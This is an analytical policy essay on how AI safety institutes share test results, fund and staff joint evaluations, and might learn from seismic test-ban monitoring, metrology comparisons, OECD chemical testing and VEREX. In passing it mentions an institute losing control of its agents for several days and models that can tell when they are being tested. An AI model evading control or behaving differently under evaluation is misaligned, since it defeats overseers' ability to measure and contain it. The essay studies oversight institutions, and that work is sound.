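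In the Canadian institute's post on disclosure, ISED argues that openness should be the default so that readers know what a score means, regulators can judge whether it applies to their decision, and other testers have enough detail to find mistakes. Evaluators should at least state the test's purpose, method, model settings and limits, and any conflict of interest.

They should withhold dangerous test material, methods for defeating safeguards, and a large share of any benchmark's questions. ISED also distinguishes between three audiences. In an invented example, a tester finds that a model gives useful help on 30 of 100 dangerous tasks:

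| Audience | What it could receive | What the tester could keep back |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The general subject, the settings, how the tester wrote and checked the questions, and a score of 30% (95% range: 22% to 40%) | The questions, the answers and any way round the safeguards |
| Trusted institutes | The same, plus sensitive details they need, after vetting | Details they don't need |
| The developer | The weaknesses, in enough detail to fix them | Some questions, for use in later tests |

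This would be better than withholding a whole subject, as Britain did with biology in 2024, because the public could at least learn that a test took place and roughly how the model did. ISED names the Network's members among the trustworthy parties that might receive methods for defeating safeguards. But it doesn't discuss secrecy law or contracts with developers, which can prevent an institute from giving its partners information it considers safe to share.

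The security objection is that each additional recipient could leak a model or an attack method. If each institute independently had a 1% chance of a leak during a test, the chance of at least one leak would be about 2% with two institutes and nearly 10% with ten. A single leak of a model that is good at finding security flaws could do serious harm. The British incident strengthens the objection, because even an institute described in a source Stan cites as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body lost control of its agents for several days. There is also a case for giving defenders a head start before more people get the model.

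But holding a model back also creates security risks. Allies use much of the same software as American organisations, so delaying their access to the model also delays their defences. A second team may notice faults that the first one missed, as happened with Singapore's mathematics score in the pilot. The risk of sharing also depends on the form of access. A copy of the model's parameters can't be recalled once it leaks, but a developer that runs the model on its own servers can cut a tester off.

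The objection is therefore strong against giving all ten institutes an unreleased model, but much weaker against sharing test settings, summary results or warnings about incidents. Partners could also learn more without getting the model if an institute with access ran their tests and returned only the scores and a description of any faults. A partner would have to reveal its questions to that institute, and probably to the developer, and trust a result it couldn't fully check. Even so, Kenya or Singapore would get more than they are publicly known to have received from the tests of Claude and o1.

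## Does it matter who pays for, staffs and runs the work?

An institute that asks a partner to run its tests depends on the partner's staff, computers and money as well as its goodwill. Budgets partly explain who leads the Network's work. The British institute has the largest known budget of any member and helped lead all three joint exercises. But the American institute wrote much of the text behind the Network's guidance with about an eighth of that budget, and the EU AI Office has led no exercise despite its large staff.

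### Budgets, staff and joint tests

Britain's institute has £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff, according to an undated page from UK AISI. The American institute gets $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). IFP, a think tank, puts the American institute's funding at about $15 million for fiscal year 2026 because it includes part of a two-year loan from a government technology fund.

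The EU AI Office employs more than 140 people, but only a little over 40 of them work in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The European Commission's page on the office gives a total of more than 125.

The table compares these figures with each member's part in the three exercises, as coded by Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). They estimated the number of authors from the order of names on the report. A dash means only that the comparison lacks a figure, not that the institute is small or keeps its budget secret.

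| Member | Annual budget | Staff | Exercises led | Exercises in which it ran models | Authors on the agent report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | £66m (undated) | Over 100 technical (undated) | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| United States | $10m (November 2026) | – | 1 | 1 | Took no part |
| EU AI Office | – | Over 140, with over 40 in AI safety (2026) | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Singapore | – | – | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Japan | – | – | 1 | 1 | 3 |
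| Australia | – | – | 0 | 2 | 14 |
| France | – | – | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| South Korea | – | – | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Canada | – | – | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Kenya | – | – | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Even the three known cases are hard to compare. The AI Office has well over 100 responsibilities, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, and most of them are unrelated to joint tests. The American figure leaves out the institute's parent agency, NIST. Congress gave NIST $56 million in fiscal year 2026 for AI work within its programme on new technologies, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), and the institute's share was about a fifth.

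The British and American institutes and the European Commission may all soon have more to spend. In October 2026, HM Treasury promised the British institute an additional £120 million but did not say over how many years (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Spread over three years, that would raise its annual budget by about 60%. The American administration asked Congress for $27 million for its institute for fiscal year 2027, but more than a month into that year ABC News still gave the allocation as $10 million. The European Commission (2026) expects about 40 openings in 2027 for contract staff to enforce the AI Act, if the budget allows.

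IFP, which wants Congress to spend more, estimates that the American institute needs $26 million a year for basic tests and standards, and $84 million for everything the government has asked it to do. The higher figure is close to the British institute's budget, but this is weak confirmation because IFP used British staffing levels as one of its checks.

### Who designs the tests and who runs them

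Adan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of authority. Design authority is the power to decide what to test and how. It includes both setting the rules, such as what counts as harm and how to score it, and contributing tasks or translations under someone else's rules. Infrastructure authority is control over the computers, data, money and model access that the test depends on.

Suppose Kenyan researchers write a task in which a fraudster asks an AI agent to impersonate a bank. Writing the task gives them some design authority. If Singapore decides what counts as a pass and runs the task on its own platform, it has the rest of the design authority and all of the infrastructure authority. The Kenyan researchers may co-author the report and still be unable to repeat the test on a new model the next year.

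In all three exercises, the institutes that led also ran models. The coding covers 29 combinations of institute and exercise, but seven are blank because the report on the 2024 pilot lists only its three leaders. Among the 22 documented roles, institutes ran models in all eight leading roles and in five of the other 14. This is not very surprising, since an institute with a working test platform is an obvious choice to lead.

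Kenya took on more of the design over time. In the multilingual exercise, its staff marked the Kiswahili responses and wrote the analysis for that language. In the agent exercise, they also built ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with the tools the agents would need. France was the only other member outside the leadership to add new tasks. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and wrote the guides for marking them. Australia, France and South Korea also helped design the agent exercise without leading it, and all three ran models themselves.

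Adan and colleagues criticise this as participation without control. They want every participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of the exercise, including its scoring. They also want participants to be free to publish separately and to keep using the tools they helped build.

Adan and colleagues found a similar pattern in twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. African teams that designed a test but depended on outsiders for the infrastructure never got beyond partial independence. Only two projects reached a high level of independence. One was a study of speech recognition by Sunbird AI in Uganda, which used about 20 hours of grant-funded computing time on high-end processors. The other, from South African universities, analysed the sentiment of tweets using the universities' own computers, some paid cloud services and volunteers. Adan and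 colleagues concede that the link between infrastructure and independence is partly a matter of definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Still, the two projects show that a team can control its own testing on a small budget, at least when it doesn't need the largest models.

Another argument by Adan and colleagues is weaker. They point out that in the agent exercise the judge models were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, the languages of people with little or no control over the tests. India is not a member of the Network. Adan and colleagues do not claim that the lack of control caused the errors, and the multilingual exercise gives a reason to doubt that it did. In that exercise the judge model disagreed with human markers most often in Japanese, although Japan was one of the exercise's leaders.

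### Is it more efficient for one institute to run the tests?

National wealth does not fully explain which countries run the models, because Canada is wealthy and has no recorded model runs either. Adan and colleagues accept that Canada, and possibly Kenya, may have agreed to specialise. The published reports don't show whether this happened, and they may also describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's.

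The practical case for specialising is good. If Singapore runs every language on one platform, a difference between the Kiswahili and Japanese results can't come from different software or token limits, as the gaps between institutes in the pilot did. It would also be wasteful for every member to build the same platform. Kenya's staff can judge a Kiswahili answer better than Singapore's can, so it makes sense for them to focus on that.

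However, a joint exercise is also supposed to check the testers' work. In the pilot, the teams discovered Singapore's error on the mathematics test because two other institutes had run the same problems. When one institute runs all the tests, a fault in its platform may affect the results in every language, and the other institutes could easily mistake it for a weakness of the model.

A second institute could repeat a small sample and leave the main run with the leader, roughly as Australia and Japan did in the multilingual exercise. If Kenya reran its own ten tasks once on each of the two agents, it would need only 20 runs. This would check Singapore's platform and give Kenyan staff practice, but it wouldn't entirely satisfy Adan and colleagues, because Singapore would still set the scoring. The efficiency argument also weakens if the same members do the same jobs in every exercise, since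 the others never learn to run a test without help.

### Who can afford to write standards?

Experts' time is the scarce resource on standards committees. The committees generally don't pay for it, so an employer, a client or a grant has to. IFP puts the full cost of a technical specialist in the American government at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, one day a week on a standard costs $70,000 a year, or about $220,000 over the 38 months that Europe's first AI standard took. European salaries are usually lower and many experts contribute less time, but even a quarter of that total is a lot for a consumer group and very little for a large software company.

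Companies do not seem to have a majority on JTC 21, the European committee, judging by the survey the European Commission cited to the Ombudsman. But that headcount does not show who does most of the drafting.

On SC 42, the worldwide committee, 49 national bodies can vote, but a new project can start once five of them name experts. So about a tenth of the voting members could write a text that the rest can only comment and vote on. Five is the minimum under the rules, and actual participation may be much wider.

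It is harder to tell whether money has changed the content of a draft. An outsider would have to match each change in the text to the expert who proposed it and to that expert's employer. For JTC 21, outsiders have neither the minutes nor a list of employers. Simcoe's study of internet standards found that more company involvement was associated with longer delays, but it didn't measure whether companies got the wording they wanted. IFP expects money to buy influence, arguing that with $84 million a year the American institute could have teams "large enough to ensure American dominance in international AI standards".

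### What keeps an international organisation active?

Evidence from older organisations suggests that good staff matter and need some freedom to act. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray, 2018) studied 70 international organisations set up to promote free trade among their members, using data from 1948 to 2013. It classed each organisation, year by year, as alive, dead or a "zombie" that keeps meeting but makes little progress on its task.

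Gray measured progress with a gravity model, a standard tool in economics that predicts how much two countries will trade from the size of their economies, the distance between their capitals, and whether they share a border, a language or a colonial past. She then subtracted predicted trade from actual trade. If the model predicts $10 billion for an organisation's members and they trade $8 billion, the gap is minus $2 billion. An organisation is alive if it meets at least once a year and the gap is zero or positive, a zombie if it still meets but the gap is negative, and dead if the main yearbook of international organisations lists it as inactive or leaves it out.

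About 52% of the organisations were alive, 38% zombies and 10% dead. The share that are dead depends heavily on the sample. *Death of international organizations*, which covers intergovernmental organisations of all kinds founded since 1815, found that more than a third had died.

Gray had no direct measure of staff quality, so she used the attractiveness of the city where the secretariat works. She judged this by the extra pay the US State Department gives employees for living in difficult places, comparing each city with other secretariat cities in the same region. For example, the trade organisation SADC has its headquarters in Gaborone, Botswana, where the extra pay was zero. COMESA, whose membership overlaps with SADC's, has its secretariat in Lusaka, Zambia, where the extra pay had reached 20% by 2007. A good official who could work for either would probably prefer Gaborone. Gray scored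 autonomy on a scale from no common institutions to institutions that take the main decisions themselves, based on what they do in practice rather than what the treaty promises.

Gray found that organisations with more autonomy and with secretariats in attractive cities were more likely to be alive. Georgetown in Guyana, home of the Caribbean trade organisation CARICOM, averaged about 1 on her hardship scale. The odds of being a zombie rather than alive are about five times as high for an organisation in a city scoring 1 as for one in a city scoring 0 (e^1.67 ≈ 5.3), with the other variables in her model held constant. When she analysed each outcome separately, unattractive cities were associated mainly with being a zombie, and low autonomy mainly with being dead.

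Governments may put an organisation in a bad location, or give it little power, because they never expected much from it. Gray tried to allow for this possibility by controlling for how similarly the members vote at the UN, how rich they are and whether they fight one another. She also points out that Guyana was relatively prosperous when CARICOM put its secretariat there. But a city's attractiveness is only a rough measure of staff quality. A crime wave in the capital could drive away officials and also hurt the trade that Gray uses to measure success. Staff are also not the only factor, since *What Kills International Organizations?* identifies outside shocks as a leading one in organisations' deaths.

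Gray's measure of staff quality would not work well for AI institutes, because London and Washington are not hardship posts and the problem there is competing with AI companies on pay. IFP says the American institute would have to pay its senior researchers more than the top of the ordinary federal scale. The Network falls outside Gray's study because she included only organisations with a physical secretariat. She notes that organisations without one can do well if they only have to coordinate. This fits the Network's record so far, since agreeing to keep test logs takes much less organisation than agreeing on how dangerous a model may be.

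In a later policy brief, Gray recommends comparing an organisation's current meetings and activities with its past ones. By that standard, the Network is still active, but its work has changed. It had held three joint exercises by July 2025 and apparently held none in 2026, but its members kept meeting and published their first guidance.

### Do money and staff predict joint output?

The British institute is the best evidence that it matters who pays for, staffs and runs the work. It has a large budget, helped lead every exercise and wrote the testing software that other institutes use. The International AI Safety Report also supports this, since it has a secretariat of fourteen and has been published almost on schedule.

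The EU AI Office is the clearest case of a large staff doing little joint testing. Its safety unit alone has more than 40 people, but the office led none of the exercises and ran models in only one. It had four authors on the agent report, the same number as Kenya, which designed ten new tasks. The office's main job is to enforce the AI Act, so this doesn't show that its staff are less productive. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, so new staff won't necessarily mean more joint tests.

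The United States shows that an institute can do a lot with a small budget. Its institute helped lead the pilot, tested Claude and o1 with the British before release, and published joint results on Kimi K3 in July 2026. But its budget understates the resources used, because it could also draw on the rest of NIST and, for the o1 tests, on security agencies. Singapore may be an even better example, because it led all three exercises and is the Network's smallest member by population. This is a guess without a headcount for its institute, since a small country can have a large one.

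The American institute also comes closest to a before-and-after comparison. By August 2026 members of Congress were asking why it had stopped publishing reports on the safety of particular AI systems, according to ABC News. The government had hired and fired one director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the staff to report to it informally. Critics feared that the White House might alter or suppress findings, while others thought closer ties could bring the institute more money.

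A budget cut probably doesn't explain the silence, because the institute had published earlier in the year with the same allocation. Loss of autonomy and the lack of a permanent director would both fit Gray's findings, but both problems arose in the same year. The institute has not been completely silent, since NIST issued its draft on human uplift studies in late November, but that draft gives advice on methods and includes no results for any particular model.

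Britain will soon provide another test, because its institute is due to get an extra £120 million just as the government breaks up the ministry it belongs to. Computer Weekly reports that Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, which he called "an eternity in AI". If the institute's joint work slows over the next year despite the extra money, lack of funding is unlikely to be the reason.

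## What do older technical bodies show about design?

The oldest AI institutes have existed for about three years, too short to show whether a way of organising joint work will last. Four cases from other fields have longer records. Seismologists spent 20 years designing a system to detect nuclear tests. National measurement institutes have checked one another's results under a common arrangement since 1999, and OECD members have had to accept one another's chemical safety tests since 1981. Experts on biological weapons finished their report ahead of schedule in 1993, but the protocol negotiators based on it collapsed in 2001.

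The successful groups (the seismologists, the measurement institutes and the OECD) all had tests that outsiders could repeat and a rule for sharing the results. Strict deadlines played almost no part in their success. The biological weapons experts had no repeatable tests or sharing rule, though they also faced a harder subject and less favorable political circumstances.

### Seismologists and the test ban

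Underground explosions were the main obstacle to verifying a ban on nuclear tests, because tremors from a small explosion are hard to tell from those of an earthquake. Experts discussed the problem in Geneva in July 1973. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), a talk by an Italian participant, reports that two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, left convinced that occasional meetings would achieve nothing. They wanted a standing group with a mandate from a political body. On 22 July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva created one, the Group of Scientific Experts. It was to specify a monitoring system, including the stations, the links between them and the centres that would process the data. For political reasons it could work only on seismic methods.

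The group had a basic design in less than 20 months. Its March 1978 report proposed more than 50 stations, which would routinely send a few measurements of each signal, such as its arrival time and strength, and send the full recording only on request. The report was ready for a UN special session on disarmament that May, but no treaty followed, and the group spent the next 18 years refining and testing the design. *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?* (Dahlman, 2013) describes three worldwide tests.

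| Test | Countries | Stations | Data centres | Main advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1984 | 37 | 75 | Moscow, Stockholm, Washington | Worldwide exchange of basic measurements |
| April–June 1991 | 34 | 60 | The same three and Canberra | Exchange of full digital recordings |
| January 1995 to early 2000 | 60 | 43 primary, 90 auxiliary | One, near Washington | Continuous operation |

The Group of Scientific Experts revised the design in response to its tests. After the 1991 test, which the group says collected 42 consecutive days of data, it replaced the four data centres with one and divided the stations into a primary network that sent data continuously and an auxiliary network that sent it on request.

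The third test was running while diplomats negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. The treaty provides for 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations. By August 1996, 32 of the primary and 38 of the auxiliary stations were taking part in the test, according to the Group of Scientific Experts' *Rapport du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques à la Conférence du désarmement* (1996). The treaty's planners left out many of the test's other auxiliary stations because too many were in North America, Europe and Australia.

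The treaty's organisation in Vienna also received the data centre's software, in a series of deliveries ending in early 2002. The group left about 1,000 pages of documentation and a frank list of faults, the kind of record that lets another team take over a system. The faults included very uneven detection across the world and estimates of an event's depth and magnitude that needed work.

The monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty operates even though the treaty has never entered into force. Some of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so. The full system has 337 stations of four types, and more than 90% of them were operating in 2025, according to the Japan Geoscience Union. It detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

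Dahlman, who chaired the group from 1983, credits its success to its long mandate, its link to a political body and its freedom to choose its own leaders. International bodies normally rotate the chair, but this group had two chairmen in 20 years and the same scientific secretary throughout. It met for only four weeks a year. Hundreds of people at national institutes did the rest of the work, building stations and analysing data at their own countries' expense.

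The former chairman has an obvious reason to praise how his group worked, but a comparison of the treaty's four monitoring technologies offers some independent support. Besides seismic stations, the system uses sensors for sound in water, very low-pitched sound in air, and radioactive particles and gases. Only seismology had a standing expert group for 20 years, and in 1996 it was the most developed of the four. Ringdal (1996) attributes this largely to the group, though he was its scientific secretary.

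Seismology also had large early funding. By 1970, six years before the group existed, the United States had spent about $450 million on research into detecting underground tests, according to Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, a history of Norway's seismological institute. The US government wanted to monitor Soviet tests and paid for stations in Norway that could do so. Without a rich government that badly wanted to detect tests, the same group with the same rules might have produced only the 1978 report.

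### How measurement institutes check one another

Each country's national measurement institute keeps its reference standards for units such as the kilogram and the volt. If a Brazilian factory buys an instrument calibrated in Germany, it needs to know that the two countries' standards agree. In October 1999 the heads of the institutes began signing CIPM's *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (1999), an arrangement drawn up by the International Committee for Weights and Measures. It isn't a treaty and creates no legal obligations. The institutes recognise one another's certificates because they regularly test one another in what they call key comparisons:

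1. A committee of specialists chooses a measurement that tests the main techniques in its field, and decides how often to repeat it.
2. Experienced institutes take the same measurement by a specified procedure, often on an object that travels from one to the next.
3. Each institute reports its result and its own estimate of the uncertainty.
4. The committee sets a reference value and calculates how far each institute is from it.
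5. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) publishes every institute's result, uncertainty and deviation under the institute's name.
6. Regional organisations repeat the exercise with more institutes. A few institutes take part in both rounds, which ties the regional results to the same reference value.

The arrangement defines an institute's "degree of equivalence" in words, as its deviation from the reference value together with the uncertainty of that deviation at a 95% level of confidence. In symbols, if institute *i* reports the value xᵢ and the reference value is R:

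dᵢ = xᵢ − R

U(dᵢ) = 2 × u(dᵢ)

Here u(dᵢ) is the standard uncertainty of the deviation, and doubling it gives roughly 95% confidence. In the simplest case, where *n* institutes work independently with the same standard uncertainty u and R is their average, u(dᵢ) = u × √(1 − 1/n). This is slightly less than u because each institute's own result is part of the average and pulls R towards it.

In a hypothetical example, four institutes weigh the same one-kilogram weight and report how far it exceeds a kilogram, in micrograms. Each has a standard uncertainty of 5 micrograms, so it promises its customers results within ±10 micrograms. The average of the four results is 17 micrograms, and the uncertainty of each institute's deviation from that average is 2 × 5 × √(3/4), or about 8.7 micrograms.

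| Institute | Result | Deviation from 17 | 95% uncertainty | Consistent with the reference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −7 | ±8.7 | Yes |
| B | 12 | −5 | ±8.7 | Yes |
| C | 14 | −3 | ±8.7 | Yes |
| D | 32 | +15 | ±8.7 | No |

Institute D would first look for a mistake, as Singapore did after its low mathematics score in the AI institutes' pilot. If D can't resolve the difference, the public database will show it, and D must either withdraw the service or state a larger uncertainty to its customers, which would have to be ±19 micrograms instead of ±10 to cover the gap. This is a mild penalty, but an institute that sells calibrations would want to avoid it. The AI institutes' Network has no equivalent, so a member whose scores are far from everyone else's can carry on testing as before.

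One difficulty in copying this for AI is that nobody knows a model's true score. In similar cases, when a specialist committee of the measurement institutes decides that a reference value makes no sense for technical reasons, it publishes only the differences between pairs of institutes. Institutes A and D, for example, differ by 22 micrograms, with an uncertainty of about 14 (2 × √(5² + 5²)). Two AI institutes could publish the difference between their scores in the same way, without settling what the model can actually do.

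But agreement between institutes doesn't prove that they are right. If A, B and C had all used the same faulty scale, D might be the only one with a correct result. The arrangement itself states that a single participant's value may be closer to the truth than the reference value. Similarly, AI institutes that run their tests on the same British software could all get the same wrong score if the software has a fault.

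The arrangement began with 38 states and two international organisations and has grown steadily, covering 258 institutes by January 2021, according to BIPM's *Revised CIPM MRA documents* (2021). CIPM's *Recommendations from the Working Group on the Implementation and Operation* (2016) reports almost 1,400 comparisons and more than 24,000 entries describing what institutes can measure. These figures show that institutes have kept volunteering for tests that could embarrass them. However, the figures come from the people who run the arrangement, and because they mostly count participants, they don't show how often a regulator accepts a foreign certificate.

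The institutes set no deadline for the first round of comparisons. They started with provisional results from comparisons made since about 1988, so that the arrangement could work while they produced better results. They could also rely on the BIPM, which already had permanent staff. In its 2016 review, CIPM called the arrangement a great success but warned that it needed significant resources, and most of the resulting reforms took until the end of 2018, according to BIPM's *Review of the implementation and operation of the CIPM MRA*.

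### One chemical test for many countries

A company selling a new pesticide on three continents might have to repeat the same animal tests for each government. A binding decision of the OECD's council has prevented much of this repetition since 1981. Members must accept safety data from another member if the laboratory used the OECD's test guidelines and followed its principles of good laboratory practice, which cover how to plan, carry out and record a study. Six countries outside the OECD, including India and Brazil, have fully joined the system.

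Governments have to accept the data, but each still decides whether the chemical is safe enough to sell. This division would suit AI well, because governments are far from agreeing on how much danger from a model is acceptable. South Korea could accept the results of a British test of a model's virology knowledge and still set a stricter limit than Britain. The two countries would need to agree only on how to run the test and how to check the laboratory.

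OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) estimates that its work on chemicals saves governments and companies more than €309 million a year after costs. About two-thirds of the total comes from pesticides. The OECD assumed that companies introduce 11 new pesticides a year, that testing each one costs €21.5 million, and that companies sell each in an average of 3.5 regions. It also assumed that, without the system, every region after the first would reject 35% of the tests and companies would have to repeat them. The yearly saving is then:

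11 × €21.5 million × 2.5 × 0.35 ≈ €207 million

The 35% is the least reliable number in this calculation, because it comes from a survey of companies that benefit from the system and had to guess what governments would do without it. But the conclusion doesn't depend on it. The OECD puts the programme's cost at €8.4 million a year, and the savings on pesticides alone would match that if regions would otherwise reject just 1.4% of the tests. The real break-even point is somewhat higher, because the OECD's figure includes the secretariat and the delegates' time and travel but not laboratory inspections.

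The secretariat accounts for €4.5 million of the cost, and the rest pays for delegates to prepare for and attend about 42 meetings a year. For comparison, the American AI institute alone has a budget of $10 million. A modest central staff can evidently keep a large system going when national laboratories and regulators do most of the work.

The OECD relies on persuasion even with a binding decision. *OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data for Chemicals*, from the Asia-Pacific economic forum APEC, calls peer pressure crucial to making members carry out what they agreed. Companies also have a strong motive to support the system, because it spares them repeated tests. AI developers have less to gain for now, because few governments require them to submit a model for testing and they have little duplication to avoid. That could change if several countries required their own tests before a model's release.

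### A punctual report and a failed protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans these weapons but provides for no routine inspections. In September 1991 its members created a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to examine how countries could check compliance "from a scientific and technical standpoint". The group's unusually exact mandate listed six criteria for judging each method, including cost, effect on research and industry, and ability to distinguish banned from permitted activities. The experts had to adopt their report by consensus, "preferably before the end of 1993".

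The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts, which studied ways to verify the ban on biological weapons, finished on 24 September 1993, three months early. It held four sessions of about two weeks each, first to list possible measures, then to examine them, evaluate them and write the report. National experts wrote the technical papers, and two UN officials assisted at the last session, which 41 countries attended. The group's *Report* (1993) assesses 21 measures, from satellite surveillance to sampling inside laboratories. It concludes that no single measure could show whether a country was breaking the ban, but that some combinations could provide useful information.

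A better test for identifying a bacterium doesn't settle why a country is growing it, because the same material and equipment can be used to make a vaccine or a weapon. A Swiss paper annexed to the report gives the example of the bacterium that causes Q fever, which a country may legitimately grow in large amounts to make a vaccine. Inspectors could easily identify the species. But if the country said it was developing a new live vaccine, they would need to compare its strain with the original one, and they could not rule out deception.

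VEREX gets full marks for delivery and punctuality, but only a middling mark for applicability, by the standards applied to the AI bodies. Its report describes what each measure can and can't do, but doesn't set out procedures that an inspector could follow. The group's mandate didn't include designing an inspection system. The measures also received little practical testing. Britain held a trial inspection at a pharmaceutical plant, and the Netherlands and Canada held one at a vaccine factory. All three countries reported that the visits had not exposed commercial secrets, but the full group still listed the protection of such secrets as unresolved.

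Diplomats did use the report. A special conference in September 1994 set up a group to negotiate a legally binding protocol. The group's mandate, quoted by Dando and Whitby (2025), refers to the measures VEREX had evaluated. In July 2001 the American government rejected the draft protocol, arguing that it would not catch violators and would endanger military and commercial secrets, and the negotiations ended without an agreement. In August 2025 verification was again on the agenda of a working group that members had created in 2022, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025).

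The VEREX experts had named both American objections as open problems eight years earlier. More trial inspections might have answered them with evidence, as the seismologists' tests did for monitoring explosions. But good evidence would not necessarily have saved the protocol. The US Senate refused to ratify the test ban treaty in 1999, even after three worldwide tests of its seismic network. The seismologists' work survived that vote partly because other governments already had stations running and a reason to keep them. VEREX left only a report, which was of little practical use without a protocol.

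### What the four records say about design

| | Mandate | Deadline | Central staff | Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic group | Specify a seismic monitoring system | None | One scientific secretary and a long-serving chairman | Participants could obtain all the data |
| Measurement institutes | Show how closely national standards agree | None for the first round | BIPM staff | Named results in a free public database |
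| OECD chemicals system | Agree on tests and accept one another's data | None for the system as a whole | Secretariat costing €4.5 million a year | Members must accept valid data |
| VEREX | Examine 21 possible measures against six criteria | "Preferably" by the end of 1993 | Two UN officials | Papers and reports of two trial inspections |

All four bodies had narrow technical mandates and delivered, so precise mandates may well help. But precision can't explain why VEREX had less lasting effect than the others, since its mandate was the most detailed. A narrow mandate can also leave the hardest question to others. VEREX didn't have to say how much evidence of cheating would be enough, and the negotiators who later took up that question never settled it.

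The case for deadlines is weaker. VEREX was the only body with a target date and it finished early, but the seismologists produced a more useful result without one. If they had been forced to finish by 1980, they could have delivered their design but none of the three worldwide tests. This is still weak evidence that AI bodies should do without deadlines, because people write histories of open-ended groups that succeeded and write less about those that met for 20 years and achieved little, like the "zombies" in Gray's study of trade organisations.

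Continuity of staff seems to have mattered more than numbers. The seismic group kept its scientific secretary for two decades, while the American AI institute lost two directors within months in 2026. The central staffs were small, but they could rely on national institutes with their own money and skilled people. This put poorer countries at a disadvantage. In June 1993 the non-aligned and other developing countries complained that VEREX's work had concentrated on the interests of developed countries, which had the expertise to run it. Kenya is in a similar position in the Network's joint exercises.

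Of the design features, sharing rules best match which bodies succeeded. The bodies whose work is still in use all let one country check or rely on another's results. But some subjects are easier to share than others, which may explain both the generous sharing and the success. The seismologists mostly exchanged recordings of natural earthquakes, which embarrassed no country, whereas VEREX was considering inspections of drug factories and military laboratories. In AI testing, sharing scores on a public benchmark is more like exchanging earthquake recordings, while testing an unreleased model for biological risks is more like inspecting a factory.

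### Does AI change too fast for the comparison?

The main objection to these analogies is that AI changes much faster than the subjects these older bodies dealt with. Seismic waves travelled through the Earth in 1996 just as they had in 1976, and a pesticide's chemical formula doesn't change. An AI benchmark can become too easy within a year or two, and the next model may fail in ways that no existing test covers. If a group took 20 years to develop a testing method, the models it was designed for would no longer be in use, however good the method was.

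One reply is that the seismologists also worked through major technical change. They first sent bulletins by telex at about 80 bits per second. By 1991 they were exchanging 3.1 megabytes a day, and the treaty's system now handles 36 gigabytes a day, more than 10,000 times as much, according to Console. Ringdal and colleagues admit that the group didn't foresee this growth, yet its 1978 design became the basis of today's network. The design survived because it specified what the parts had to do and left room for better equipment.

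This reply answers only half of the objection, because the seismologists' instruments changed but what they measured did not. The network also became somewhat dated. Dahlman warns that a system defined by treaty can become obsolete, and notes that scientists have since built many other seismic stations of the same quality. Together these stations can monitor a given area far better than the official network alone.

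A better reply is to separate the procedure for comparing laboratories from what they measure. The measurement institutes' committees keep a list of comparisons and can revise it without renegotiating the arrangement. The OECD's 1981 decision likewise covers test guidelines written later. AI institutes could agree once on how to run a comparison, publish the results and deal with an outlier, then choose a new model and new tasks for each round.

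AI safety institutes would have an easier job than the measurement institutes in one respect, because they can send an exact copy of an open-weight model anywhere within hours, while a metal weight can get scratched in transit between laboratories. Singapore and South Korea published the results of their second round of agent tests five months after those of the first, whereas more than six years passed between the seismologists' first two worldwide tests.

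The objection still holds in one respect. Institutes that agree closely on this year's model may disagree about the next one, especially if it can tell when someone is testing it, whereas a weight doesn't change because it is being measured. Seismologists did have to worry about deception, since a government can muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but the methods of hiding an explosion changed slowly and obeyed known physics. AI institutes would therefore have to repeat their comparisons much more often than the older bodies did, probably with every major generation of models.

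## Can technical work continue when governments disagree?

Rival states can do technical work together. The United States and the Soviet Union both ran data centres for the seismologists' first worldwide test in 1984, during a tense stretch of the Cold War. There is less evidence of such cooperation in AI. The American institute kept writing test methods after its government changed policy in 2025, but it is not on the participant lists for the Network's second and third joint tests. The United States and China held an official dialogue on AI in September 2026 and agreed to warn each other of serious incidents, but by early December neither had published a procedure for these warnings.

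### The case that politics decides

In autumn 2026 the British institute lost access to new American models at the White House's request, and it could reportedly regain access within weeks. Nothing in the institute's design explains this. Good design may also result from politics. If governments fund a secretariat mainly when they already want the work done, giving one to a body whose members don't want results would change little.

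The biggest failures also look political. In 2001, the American government rejected a draft protocol for biological weapons inspections, ending nearly seven years of work. And because China is outside the Network, the ten members could perfect their procedures and still not have a method that Chinese regulators had agreed to.

If politics decides everything, though, we should expect joint work to stop when an important government turns against it. US dealings with the Network since 2025 are a rough test of this.

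### What stopped in 2025 and what went on

Donald Trump returned to the presidency on 20 January 2025. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out the tasks of the American institute, now renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to NIST, CAISI was to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards.

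| Activity | In 2024 | From 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Network meetings | Chaired the first, in San Francisco | Hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025 |
| The Network's joint tests | Helped lead the pilot | Missing from the participant lists of the second and third |
| Test methods | Helped choose the Network's priorities | Wrote the draft behind much of the Network's guidance |
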